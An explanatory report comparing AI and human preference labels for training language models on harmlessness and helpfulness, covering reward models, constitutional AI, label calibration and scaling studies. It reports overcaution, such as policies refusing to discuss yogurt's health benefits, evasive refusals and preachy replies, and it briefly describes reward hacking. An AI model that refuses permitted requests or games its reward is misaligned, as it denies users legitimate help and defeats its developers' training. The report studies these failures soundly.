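# How close AI feedback comes to human feedback in labelling harmlessness and helpfulness

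## What is AI feedback, and how is its quality measured?

AI feedback is a language model's judgment of text that a language model wrote. Usually, the judging model sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Developers then train a model on these choices, as they would on choices made by people. The older method, which uses human choices, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the variant with a model as judge is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Developers use AI feedback mostly because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, while a model can produce judgments in bulk. How good the AI judgments are depends a lot on what one measures.

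### Training on human feedback

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. This gives the model knowledge and fluency, but does not make it especially likely to do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the now-standard three-step method that OpenAI used to address this in its InstructGPT models.

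The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and the model learns to imitate them. SFT teaches the model most of what it needs to behave like an assistant, but good responses take a long time to write, and for qualities like tone or safety there is often no single correct answer to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

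The second step collects comparisons. The model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a person, the labeller, picks the best one. That choice is recorded as a preference label. A second model, called the reward model (or, in Anthropic's papers, the preference model), is trained on tens of thousands of these labels. It takes a prompt and a single response and outputs a numerical score. It is typically a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that produces this score.

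There is a small puzzle here, because nobody ever gave the responses a score. The labels only record who won. The usual solution is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Training then minimizes this loss for each pair:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

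Suppose the reward model gives the preferred response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person would choose the preferred response. The loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31, and training would adjust the scores much more strongly towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same loss, and a reward of 1.5 means nothing by itself.

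The third step is reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model, now called the policy, writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Because the reward model only imitates human judgment, a policy trained only to raise that score can end up producing strange text that scores well but that people dislike, a failure known as reward hacking. To limit this, developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of the SFT model.

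No person looks at the responses in that third step. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI* that RLHF already gets its reward from an AI model trained on human labels.

### Where the AI labeller comes in

RLAIF replaces the person in the second step with an AI. The reward model still learns from the labels, and the policy still learns from the reward model. Liu and colleagues describe the AI statistically, as a proxy for the probability that a person prefers one response to another. The questions are how well the proxy matches people and how its biases affect later training.

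AI labels can replace some or all of the human labels. For constitutional AI, Anthropic trained one reward model on AI labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness. A short list of written principles, called the constitution, guided the AI labeller. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained separate reward models on AI labels alone and on human labels alone, which allows a more direct comparison of AI and human feedback.

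Suppose a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, a request that appears in the constitutional AI paper. Response A names an app for the job, and response B is a refusal on the grounds that hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. To get an AI label for this pair, a script pastes the conversation into a template, followed by a principle, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each pair. They also put a few worked examples of the task at the top of the prompt.

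The labeller does not have to write anything at this point, because a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. The script can read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and rescale them to add up to 1. For example, if the model gave A a probability of 0.06 and B a probability of 0.54, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, the rescaled probabilities would be 0.10 for A and 0.90 for B.

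Some models show position bias, favouring whichever response is in a particular slot regardless of its content. Lee and colleagues therefore run each pair twice, once in each order, and average the results. If the refusal gets 0.90 in the first order and 0.70 in the second, the final label is 0.80 for the refusal and 0.20 for the app. If a labeller always gave 0.90 to the second slot, the refusal would get 0.90 and then 0.10, which averages to 0.50, so the label would correctly show no preference.

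The 0.80/0.20 result is a soft label, as opposed to a hard label that just names a winner. The loss handles it by weighting the two possible outcomes:

$$\text{loss} = -0.8 \log \sigma(d) - 0.2 \log \sigma(-d)$$

where d is the refusal's score minus the other response's score. This is smallest when σ(d) equals 0.8, at a gap of about 1.39. A hard label has no such resting point: the loss keeps shrinking as the gap widens, so the reward model learns to be as confident about a close call as about an obvious one.

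Developers can also ask the labeller to reason in writing before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. The script appends the reasoning to the prompt and then reads the probabilities. This tends to make the soft label less informative, because after a text that argues for B, the next token is almost certain to be "B". Bai and colleagues therefore clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which keeps the labeller's choice but removes most of its apparent confidence.

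Two methods avoid using a reward model. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the labeller rates each new response from 1 to 10 while the policy trains. The reward is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the labeller gives each one and rescaled to run from −1 to 1. One reason for this is that a reward model becomes outdated during training, because it learned from the early policy's responses and later has to score quite different ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference labels, without reinforcement learning.

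### Harmlessness and helpfulness as labelling tasks

Choosing the better of two responses is a different task for helpfulness than for harmlessness. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected a separate set of comparisons for each at Anthropic, and much of the later research uses these sets. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked an assistant for help with writing, questions or plans, and at each turn picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the assistant into using abusive language or helping with something like a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* response, so the other one counts as preferred. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

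The instructions to AI labellers can be just as brief. For the dialogue tasks, Lee and colleagues used a sentence or two to tell their labellers to choose the most helpful and honest response, or the most harmful one. Summarization, the third task they tested, lends itself to a more explicit standard, so they spelled out coherence, accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality.

The two dialogue tasks, helpfulness and harmlessness, conflict. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless but unhelpful, while one that does whatever the user wants will explain how to make anthrax if asked. Reinforcement learning makes the conflict worse because refusing is easy to learn. A policy only has to recognize a risky request and produce a stock phrase, whereas being helpful requires knowledge.

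The way Anthropic collected its harmlessness labels added to the problem, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge in that earlier paper. Workers always picked the worse response, which produced plenty of evidence about what to avoid but very little about what an excellent reply to a dangerous request looks like, such as one that explains the danger and tries to talk the user out of it. A refusal that does neither is usually called *evasive*. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes what this can lead to. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, policies trained for the same public dataset refused to discuss the health benefits of yogurt, and the harmlessness reward model rewarded them for refusing.

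Projects have given labellers different instructions for settling conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For the tests in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues asked workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, although the human training labels came from a period when workers had no such instruction. Two careful people following different instructions can give the same pair opposite labels. An AI labeller whose principles discourage evasiveness will be marked wrong when compared with human labels that rewarded it, but this is little evidence about its ability to recognize harm.

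### Four ways to check the labels

The easiest check to run is label agreement, the share of pairs on which the AI labeller picks the same response as the human labeller. A soft label first becomes a single choice, so 0.80/0.20 counts as a vote for the first response. Random guessing scores 50% on average. The check requires no training, so it is convenient for comparing labellers of different sizes or trying out prompts.

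This measure treats the human label as correct. People often disagree with each other about the same pair, so 100% is not a realistic target, and some of the AI labeller's "errors" will be mistakes by the human. The measure leaves out the AI labeller's confidence, so a preference of 0.51 counts the same as one of 0.99. It also doesn't show the pattern of the errors, which I think matters most for training.

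Two labellers can each agree with people on 90% of pairs but affect training differently. If one labeller's errors are random, they largely cancel out over thousands of pairs, so the reward model can end up more accurate than the labels it learned from. If the other labeller errs whenever the worse response is the longer and more confident one, the reward model learns to favour long, confident responses, and the policy then learns to produce them.

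Reward-model accuracy tests the labels indirectly, through a reward model trained on them. It is the share of human-labelled pairs, kept out of training, on which the reward model gives the human's choice the higher score. It shows whether the labels contain something that a model can learn and apply to new pairs. But it favours human feedback over AI feedback, because the test labels usually come from the same pool of people as the human training labels. A reward model trained on human labels can therefore score higher by learning that pool's quirks, an advantage that a model trained on AI labels lacks.

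Accuracy also depends on which pairs go into the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of response pairs, and warns that standard benchmarks can mislead because during training the reward model scores only the current policy's own responses. Training shifts those responses toward whatever the reward model overrates, so an error that is rare in the test set can become common in the policy's responses. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, accordingly treats its own scores as only a rough signal of how training will turn out.

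The last measure is the trained-model outcome, where people rate the finished policy's responses. For helpfulness and summarization, the usual figure is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one policy's response to another's. Anthropic's papers convert win rates into Elo scores, which are also used in chess. A lead of 100 Elo points means a win rate of about 64%. For harmlessness, Lee and colleagues used a harmless rate, the share of responses that raters call harmless, because two responses are often equally safe and ranking them would be arbitrary.

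Human ratings of models trained on the feedback are the measure closest to what developers care about, but also the hardest to interpret. Few results exist because each requires a full training run and a new round of ratings. A poor result might come from bad labels, a weak reward model or badly chosen training settings. A tie between human and AI feedback might mean that the labels are equally good, or that the rest of the pipeline was too limited for better labels to improve the model. The raters also have biases, such as preferring longer answers, and they are not the users who wrote the prompts.

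All three measures rely on the judgment of hired raters. A fourth instead uses test questions for which researchers wrote both responses and decided in advance which was better. Anthropic's set covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It began with 221 comparisons, and Bai and colleagues added 217 harder ones for *Constitutional AI*, mostly about subtle harms, including cases where an evasive response is the wrong choice. In one of the original comparisons, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits it doesn't know. The worse response gets the number of electors wrong, but a hurried rater might reward it because it is a fluent explanation.

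Questions like this can test an AI labeller and a human-trained reward model against the same answers, and neither has the advantage of having learned from the people who wrote the questions. But the answers are still the opinions of a small group of researchers at one company, and responses written by hand may not resemble what models write. With only 438 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a sampling error of nearly four percentage points either way, so a lead of two or three points between labellers could easily be due to chance.

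## Do larger models get better at judging which response is less harmful?

The idea that larger AI labellers judge harm better comes mostly from a few tests that Bai and colleagues ran for *Constitutional AI*. They showed pairs of responses to language models of different sizes, and the larger models picked the better response more often. The largest had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model that are usually used to measure its size. *Constitutional AI* predicted that models larger than this would judge about as well as reward models trained on human labels.

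Later results broadly support the finding that larger models are better at judging plainly harmful text, but size matters less than the 2022 tests suggested. In one recent experiment, a 1B model with a few worked examples in its prompt outperformed a 70B model with none.

### The 2022 tests

The main test used Anthropic's 438 hand-written comparisons. Anthropic had added 217 harder comparisons to the original 221 because language models now got well over 90% of the originals right, which left too little room to show whether a larger model was better. Eight months earlier, Bai and colleagues had reported 86% on the original questions for a reward model trained on human labels, and Google's paper on its Pathways language model had reported an average of 75% for people.

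The human-trained reward models in this test had learned from several hundred thousand preference labels. The ordinary language models instead picked a response directly, as an AI labeller does. Some had only been pre-trained, while others had also been trained with RLHF for helpfulness. None of them had learned from human labels about harm, so the test showed how far a model's general knowledge could replace a large set of human judgments.

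Accuracy rose with model size, and chain of thought raised it considerably further for the larger models. A small model's written reasoning is probably too unreliable to help much. Bai and colleagues got another small gain by having the model reason about each question five separate times and averaging the probabilities. Suppose four of the five attempts give the refusal probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97, and the fifth makes a reasoning error and gives it 0.02. The average is 0.79, so the label still favours the refusal. The averaged label also reflects some doubt, whereas a single chain of thought tends to produce a probability close to 0 or 1.

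Even with this help, the 52B judges only approached the performance of the human-trained reward models. Bai and colleagues also suggested that large language models might be approaching the performance of crowdworkers, but the comparison they report uses reward models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Crowdworkers and these reward models are not interchangeable, as the scores of 86% and 75% on the older questions show.

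Two smaller tests used conversations from Anthropic's red teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In one, the judging model had to decide whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically in each of 254 conversations. The researchers kept only conversations that both the original worker and an independent reviewer had given the lowest or the highest harm rating, and they balanced the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. The crowdworkers' messages were usually nasty whatever the assistant did, which may have confused the smaller models. Worked examples and chain of thought both improved accuracy a lot.

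In the other test, the model had to choose which of nine common labels described the harm in each of 287 harmful conversations. Guessing would score about 11%. Bai and colleagues concluded from the two tests that AI would become more useful for spotting harm as models improved. However, the 254 conversations were deliberately easy cases. In training, a labeller mostly compares two responses from the same policy, and these responses are often about equally bad or differ only in tone.

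The researchers also checked whether the 52B labeller was well calibrated, meaning that when it gives its choices a probability of 80%, it is right about 80% of the time. It was reasonably well calibrated on the 438 comparisons. Calibration matters because the reward model learns from these probabilities, and Bai and colleagues found that soft labels led to much better results than hard ones. The calibration result applies to labels made without chain of thought. It also comes from test questions written by researchers, so the labeller could still be overconfident about real pairs from a policy.

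### Would larger models catch up with human-trained reward models?

The human-trained reward models were a weaker baseline than they appear. Bai and colleagues suspect that these models learned to reward evasive answers from older harmlessness labels, collected before labellers were told to mark evasion down. A reward model that had learned those labels well could therefore fail on the harder questions where an evasive answer is wrong, while a language model that was never trained on them would not have picked up that preference from them. If an AI judge catches up with the reward models under these conditions, part of its gain comes from the change in the definition of harmlessness.

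The test format also favoured the language models. They could compare the two responses directly, and some could reason before choosing, whereas a reward model scores each response separately.

Another difficulty is that the prediction concerns a single accuracy figure for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, although accuracy on each can change differently with model size. *Prometheus 2* (2024), a paper about open models trained to evaluate text, reports separate results for the original 221 comparisons. Meta's Llama 2 chat models got 62% of the harmlessness comparisons right at 7B, 78% at 13B and 81% at 70B. On helpfulness, their accuracy rose from 56% to 71%, then fell to 63%.

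The harmlessness percentages are consistent with a subset of only 58 questions, so the 70B model answered just two more correctly than the 13B model. The 13B model answered nine more correctly than the 7B model, which is more convincing evidence that larger models judge harmlessness better.

The 70B model's result is also a check on the 52B prediction. Although the model is well above that size, it got only 69% of the 221 comparisons right overall, far below the 86% that Anthropic's human-trained reward model scored two years earlier. The two studies used different prompts and training, so this is only a rough comparison, but it shows that a model with more than 52B parameters can still be a poor judge.

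Training for the task helped a lot. Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, got 88% of the harmlessness comparisons right with prompting alone. A model of the same size trained on examples of evaluation got 97%, the same as GPT-4. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus got all of them right. Across all 221 comparisons, GPT-4 scored 91% and Claude 3 Opus 95%, so by 2024 the best general-purpose models clearly outscored the old human-trained reward model on its own test.

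The prediction seems to have come true, but it is hard to tell whether size is the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of these models. The questions had also been public for years, so some may have been in the training data. And since Anthropic's researchers wrote the answers, Anthropic's models may have an advantage in guessing what those researchers would prefer.

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) used a larger labeller, a pretrained 175B model, in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. Another model first wrote 97,706 questions probing for traits such as a desire for power or self-preservation, and a small assistant wrote two responses to each. The labeller then picked a response according to one of nine broad principles, for example by choosing the one that was "less risky for humanity in the long run". The researchers trained reward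 models of five sizes, from 6.4B to 175B, on these labels.

Kundu and colleagues tested the resulting models on the same 438 comparisons and on 500 new pairs where four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the less harmful response. On the 500 pairs, the 175B reward model trained on AI labels beat a reward model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. This is fairly strong evidence, because using crowdworkers' judgments as the right answers should have favoured the model trained on crowdworkers' labels. The questions used to train the AI-labelled model also weren't about ordinary harms like insults or illegal advice. On the 438 mixed comparisons, the researchers claim only that overall performance held up.

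However, the experiment doesn't quite test the original prediction by Bai and colleagues, which was about language models used directly as judges. Kundu and colleagues measured reward models trained on a judge's labels, and they varied only the size of the reward model, keeping the labeller at 175B parameters. The result shows that a 175B labeller can produce harmlessness labels good enough to compete with human ones, but not how much worse a 52B labeller would have done.

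Kundu and colleagues also found a case where larger reward models got worse. They trained a second series on labels made with principles that targeted five specific traits, such as seeking power or taking risks. They checked whether the reward models preferred the safe answer to questions about these traits, such as whether the assistant would say it ought to shape politics and the economy to suit its own goals. Performance jumped somewhere between 52B and 175B parameters rather than rising steadily with size, and the largest model recognized most of the traits well.

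On the 500 crowdworker pairs, accuracy in this second series fell as the reward models grew. The larger models had become better at what the labels taught, but this carried over less well to ordinary harm. Larger models apparently learn narrow labels more thoroughly, which helps only if those labels cover the relevant kinds of harm. Reward models trained on the broader principles had less of this problem, and even the smaller ones recognized ordinary harm rather well.

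The size of the model that writes the responses also matters. With the labeller and principles unchanged, responses from a 6.4B assistant produced better trait reward models than responses from a 22B or 175B assistant. Kundu and colleagues suspect that the smaller assistant's responses were more varied, which gave the labeller a real choice between the two in each pair. When the 175B assistant wrote the responses, the jump in performance between the 52B and 175B reward models disappeared, and even the largest reward model never became very good.

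### Size and harm judging in newer models

Two more recent studies compare models of several sizes from the same family, so many of the differences between developers don't affect the comparison. Both have the models classify single texts, which tests whether a model recognizes harm but not whether it can pick the less harmful of two similar responses.

*Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification* (Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro, 2025) tested four Llama 3 models on texts about mental health. The models labelled each text safe, borderline or unsafe, first from the category names alone and then with three worked examples of each category in the prompt. In a separate test, they named the type of harm in unsafe texts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns show results from the harm-naming test with worked examples.

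| Model size | Safe, borderline or unsafe: no examples | Safe, borderline or unsafe: with examples | Naming the harm: drugs | Naming the harm: violence and hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 49.5 | 80.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3B | 50.9 | 78.0 | 11.5 | 90.3 |
| 8B | 48.7 | 80.6 | 68.9 | 63.5 |
| 70B | 66.1 | 87.4 | 70.5 | 85.7 |

Between 1B and 8B, size made practically no difference to the three-way task. The 70B model was clearly better, but nine examples in the prompt improved every model by more than the gap between 1B and 70B. The small models evidently had much of the required knowledge but lacked a clear account of the researchers' criteria. In AI feedback generally, a developer whose small labeller performs badly may be able to fix the prompt instead of paying for a larger model.

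Accuracy in naming the type of harm depended more on model size, though unevenly. For drugs, it rose from zero to about 70%. For violence and hate, the 3B model beat the 8B model by a wide margin. This held over five runs of 100 texts each, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 1B model's zeros came in the same test where it got 100% of the texts about suicide and self-harm right, which is what one would expect if it gave that answer every time. Pinzuti and colleagues describe this as perfect performance in suicide detection, but the model could not tell suicide from drug use.

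Fine-tuning then brought the 1B model to an average of 86% across these three types of harm, about level with the 70B model's 84% with examples. This is promising for small labellers, but the reference labels are artificial. The researchers took real posts from online mental health datasets and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one in a safe, a borderline and an unsafe version. The correct label is the version GPT-3.5 was told to write. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned how GPT-3.5 writes unsafe text, which would be of little use elsewhere. The four Llama models also come from three releases, with the 70B model from the newest, so some of its lead may reflect better training.

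*AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) used real conversations and much newer models. Its dataset contains 2,123 conversations with the companion chatbot Replika that users had posted on Reddit as screenshots. Twenty language models each sorted the conversations into eight types of harm, such as manipulation or verbal aggression, and a ninth category for no harm.

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, accuracy rose from 53% at 4B to 76% at 30B. In the larger Mistral models, it rose only from 78% to 79%. GPT-4o scored highest at 86% (85% in another passage), slightly ahead of the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both at 83%. Ren and colleagues conclude that performance improves with scale.

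Sexual content makes up about 48% of the dataset, so a program that always gave that label would score about 48%, only five points below Qwen3 4B and well above Llama 3 8B's 26%. Only 465 of the conversations (22%) count as harmless, so a model that too readily labels conversations harmful loses few points for it.

The larger Qwen3 models were more likely to label harmless conversations as harmful. The false alarm rate was 3% for the 4B model, 34% for the 8B model, 52% for the 14B model and 69% for the 30B model. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from a greater tendency to label conversations as harmful, since most of the test conversations are harmful. Size may not be the main cause of the rise in false alarms, because the 4B model was a version that reasons before answering, and the reasoning version of the 30B model had a false alarm rate of only 12%.

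A bigger problem is that the researchers used answers from the models under test to help set the reference labels. They first had six Llama and Qwen models screen 43,851 conversation snippets for harm, and kept only those that at least four models flagged. One human annotator then assigned each to a category. Separately, the researchers took the most common answer among all 20 models under test. The annotator's labels agreed only moderately with these answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The annotator then reviewed the labels using the models' answers as a reference, and the researchers treated the revised labels as correct.

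The models being tested therefore helped set the labels they were scored against. This favours a model that tends to agree with the other 19, while one that correctly spots something the majority missed may be marked wrong. GPT-4o's three-point lead over two newer models is larger than expected from sampling error with 2,123 conversations, but it could easily come from this procedure. The lead is weak evidence that models have stopped getting better at judging harm, and the Qwen3 series is likewise weak evidence that they get reliably better with size.

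The false alarm rates also seem inconsistent with the screening. If every conversation in the dataset was flagged by at least four of the six screening models, their false alarm rates on the harmless conversations should average at least 67%, but the published rates average about 45%. The models were prompted for both a safe-or-unsafe verdict and a category, so the screening may have used one and the published rates the other.

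In the 2022 tests, chain of thought clearly helped Anthropic's larger models. Ren and colleagues, however, found that versions of a model that reason before answering were not consistently more accurate than versions that don't. Their prompt had every model give its label before its explanation, so the versions without reasoning answered without working anything out first. Reasoning may help less when the task is to match a conversation to a list of definitions than when it is to weigh two responses against each other.

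## Does training on AI harmlessness labels work as well as training on human ones?

In Anthropic's constitutional AI experiment, crowdworkers rated the models trained on AI harmlessness labels as less harmful than the models trained on human ones. Bai and colleagues concluded that AI labels had equalled or exceeded human feedback for harmlessness. Much of the lead probably comes from a change in how Anthropic viewed flat refusals. They counted as good answers when the human labels were collected, but raters in the final test were told to mark them down.

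### Critique and revision

The experiment started with a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF only for helpfulness, so it would readily help with a crime. Bai and colleagues gave it 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of these and a language model wrote the rest. The model answered each prompt, then critiqued and revised its answer four times, each time following an instruction drawn at random from a list of 16.

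One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first recommended small items like candy and batteries. It then noted in its critique that this was practical advice on committing a crime, and revised its answer to tell the user not to steal and to suggest food banks. The later rounds added little. In the second critique, the model called its revision "perfect". In the fourth, it wrote that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, so the final version no longer mentioned that theft is illegal. That concern probably came from one of the 16 instructions, which is about content unsuitable for children.

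Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. Asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well for large models, but not for small ones. Reward models trained on human labels scored the answers as more harmless and less helpful after each round of revision.

The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the revised answers from all four rounds, mixed with ordinary answers from the helpful model to preserve helpfulness. The resulting SFT model was less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than a model trained with RLHF on human harmlessness labels, and it was less helpful than either.

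The SFT stage mainly prepares the model for reinforcement learning, which can only reward behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If the model never explains why it objects to a request, the labeller has no explanations to prefer.

### The AI labels

The SFT model wrote two responses to each of the 182,831 prompts, and a pre-trained language model chose between them using one of 16 labelling principles, which were separate from the critique instructions. Some of the principles are quite loose, such as choosing the response that sounds most like something Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say. Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that drawing one at random for each pair produced a more robust reward model than using the same one throughout.

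They combined these 182,831 AI labels with 135,296 human labels for helpfulness and trained a single reward model on the mixture. The experiment therefore did not test whether AI labels work for helpfulness. Human feedback also influenced the results through the helpful RLHF model, which wrote the critiques and revisions. In a second version of the experiment, that model also did the labelling, reasoning with chain of thought before each choice.

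### Soft and clamped labels

Bai and colleagues found that soft labels worked better than hard ones, and close calls help explain why. Suppose the labeller gives the politer response a probability of 0.55 in each of 100 similar pairs. A reward model trained on these soft labels learns to score the politer response higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Hard labels round each 0.55 up to 1, so the reward model learns a much larger gap, and the policy then earns a large reward for a quality that the labeller only slightly favoured.

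Hard labels from people lose less information than hard labels from a model, because people disagree with each other. If 55 out of 100 workers choose the politer response, their votes average to 0.55. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) formalizes this assumption by treating each hard label as a random draw from an underlying preference probability and a soft label as an estimate of that probability. A model that always reports its likelier option isn't drawing at random, so rounding its probabilities discards information that a crowd's votes would have kept.

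Soft labels help only if the probabilities are roughly right, and chain of thought pushed nearly all of them close to 0 or 1. A label of 0.99 trains the reward model toward a gap of about 4.6 between the two responses' scores. Capping the label at 0.8 reduces this gap to 1.4, and capping it at 0.6 reduces it to 0.4. Bai and colleagues found that clamping the probabilities to 20–80% helped slightly and that 40–60% helped more. Without clamping, the policies learned to give more extreme responses, as one would expect when the reward gap is eleven times as large as with a cap of 0.6.

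But clamping does not restore the lost information. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, and a close call still gets the same label as an obvious one. Averaging the probabilities from several chains of thought for each pair would distinguish the two, but labelling would take several times as much compute.

The evidence for these findings is thinner than its influence might suggest. Bai and colleagues give no figures for soft, hard or clamped labels, and describe the improvements only as qualitative impressions. Kundu and colleagues later rounded their AI labels to hard ones when they mixed them with human helpfulness labels, which were also hard. The resulting policy did well, so hard AI labels evidently don't rule out good results.

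More recent work on AI judges supports using the probabilities. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the average of a judge's probability distribution consistently gave better judgments than its most likely answer, and that chain of thought can collapse the distribution, often making the judgments worse. But newer judges' token probabilities may be badly calibrated to begin with. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared a judge's token probabilities with the actual winners of 490 pairs. In the group where the judge gave response A an average probability of 3%, A won 31% of the time. When the judge instead wrote out a probability as part of its answer, the average error fell from 0.27 to 0.12. A developer who takes soft labels from a newer model's token probabilities, the method Anthropic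 used in 2022, could end up training on many overconfident labels.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers compared the trained models by conversing with two at a time and picking the response they preferred at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 model snapshots from various points in training. They converted the results to Elo scores, on which a 100-point lead means a win rate of about 64%. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot was in about 680 harmlessness comparisons, which is enough to distinguish two snapshots about 40 points apart, but not 10.

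One baseline model was trained with human feedback for helpfulness only, and the other with human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The second was less harmful but also less helpful, which is the usual trade-off. Bai and colleagues plotted helpfulness against harmlessness for every snapshot, and the models trained on AI harmlessness labels were less harmful than the baselines at any given level of helpfulness. The version with chain of thought seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without.

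Bai and colleagues also measured absolute harm. In earlier red teaming, workers had rated from 0 to 4 how well they had succeeded in getting a model to say something harmful. The researchers trained a model to predict these ratings and applied it to 256 responses to each of 64 new prompts. Predicted harm rose during training for the helpful-only model, and fell for the model trained on human harmlessness labels and both models trained on AI ones. The researchers warn that the scores may be poorly calibrated because workers differ in how they use such a scale.

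Too much training on AI labels made the models worse in a way the reward model didn't detect. Some replies became harsh, and others ended in stock reassurances. One model, asked whether white people are superior to other races, correctly said no, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some of the labeller's principles, and three of the 16 now include a warning against preachy, accusatory or condescending responses.

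Human labels can lead to much the same failure. In their earlier paper, Bai and colleagues describe policies that told users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. They attribute this to training too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness.

### How much of the lead came from the labels?

The change in instructions affected the scores. Late in training, the human-labelled model's harmlessness Elo fell even though its predicted harm was also falling. Bai and colleagues suspect that the model was becoming increasingly evasive, so it probably lost points for refusing badly rather than for doing more harm.

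In an appendix, the researchers describe the AI-labelled model with chain of thought as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" than the human-labelled ones. This is a narrower claim than saying that AI feedback equals or exceeds human feedback. The sample responses fit it well, and they differ most where the human-labelled model refused to answer. Asked about the best career path for a woman, the human-labelled model replied that it was unable to respond, while the AI-labelled model recommended following one's passion and listed some fields. When a user said that her husband hits her, both models told her to contact a domestic violence hotline.

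Much of the drop in evasiveness in the new models may have come from the SFT stage and the human helpfulness labels rather than the AI labels. None of the 16 labelling principles mentions evasion, although five favour a response that is helpful or that answers the user. The revised answers used for SFT were already rarely evasive, so the labeller would seldom have had an evasive response to reject. The human helpfulness labels also reward engaging with the user.

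The starting models also differed. Reinforcement learning on human labels started from a plain pre-trained model, while the AI-labelled runs started from the SFT model, which was already more helpful and more harmless. The human labels compared responses from older models, but the AI labels compared responses from that same SFT model, so at the start of reinforcement learning the reward model scored the kind of text it had been trained on. Bai and colleagues suspected that this match would improve results.

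Anthropic had hired most of its earlier labellers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but the raters for the new tests came from Surge AI. The human-labelled model was therefore trained on one group's judgements of harmlessness and tested by another group. It may also have had fewer labels to train on. The dataset in the 2022 paper on human feedback had about 44,000 harmlessness comparisons, roughly a quarter of the number of AI labels, although the baseline for *Constitutional AI* may have used more. Having more labels is a benefit of AI feedback, but it doesn't make the individual labels better.

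Nearly all of these differences favour the AI-labelled models, so the experiment can't show that AI labels are better than human ones. A fair test would have had people label the same pairs under the new instructions, then trained both models from the same starting point. Bai and colleagues did not run such a test, though Lee and colleagues at Google later came closer to it.

The experiment shows that Anthropic could train a less evasive model without any human harmlessness labels, which is useful to a developer whether or not AI labels are more accurate than human ones. Anthropic no longer wanted flat refusals, and changing this with human feedback would have meant collecting tens of thousands of new labels. Using AI feedback, the researchers could rewrite a few sentences of the labeller's instructions and run it again.

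### One general principle

In 2023, Kundu and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment at Anthropic, although it compared different kinds of AI labels with each other. They trained three 175B policies on the same prompts, starting each from the same partly trained helpful model. One policy learned from ordinary constitutional AI labels, and the other two learned from labels made with nine broad principles, which all express the general idea of doing what is best for humanity.

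| Harmlessness labels | Human helpfulness labels | Helpfulness, rated by crowdworkers | Harmlessness, rated by crowdworkers | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
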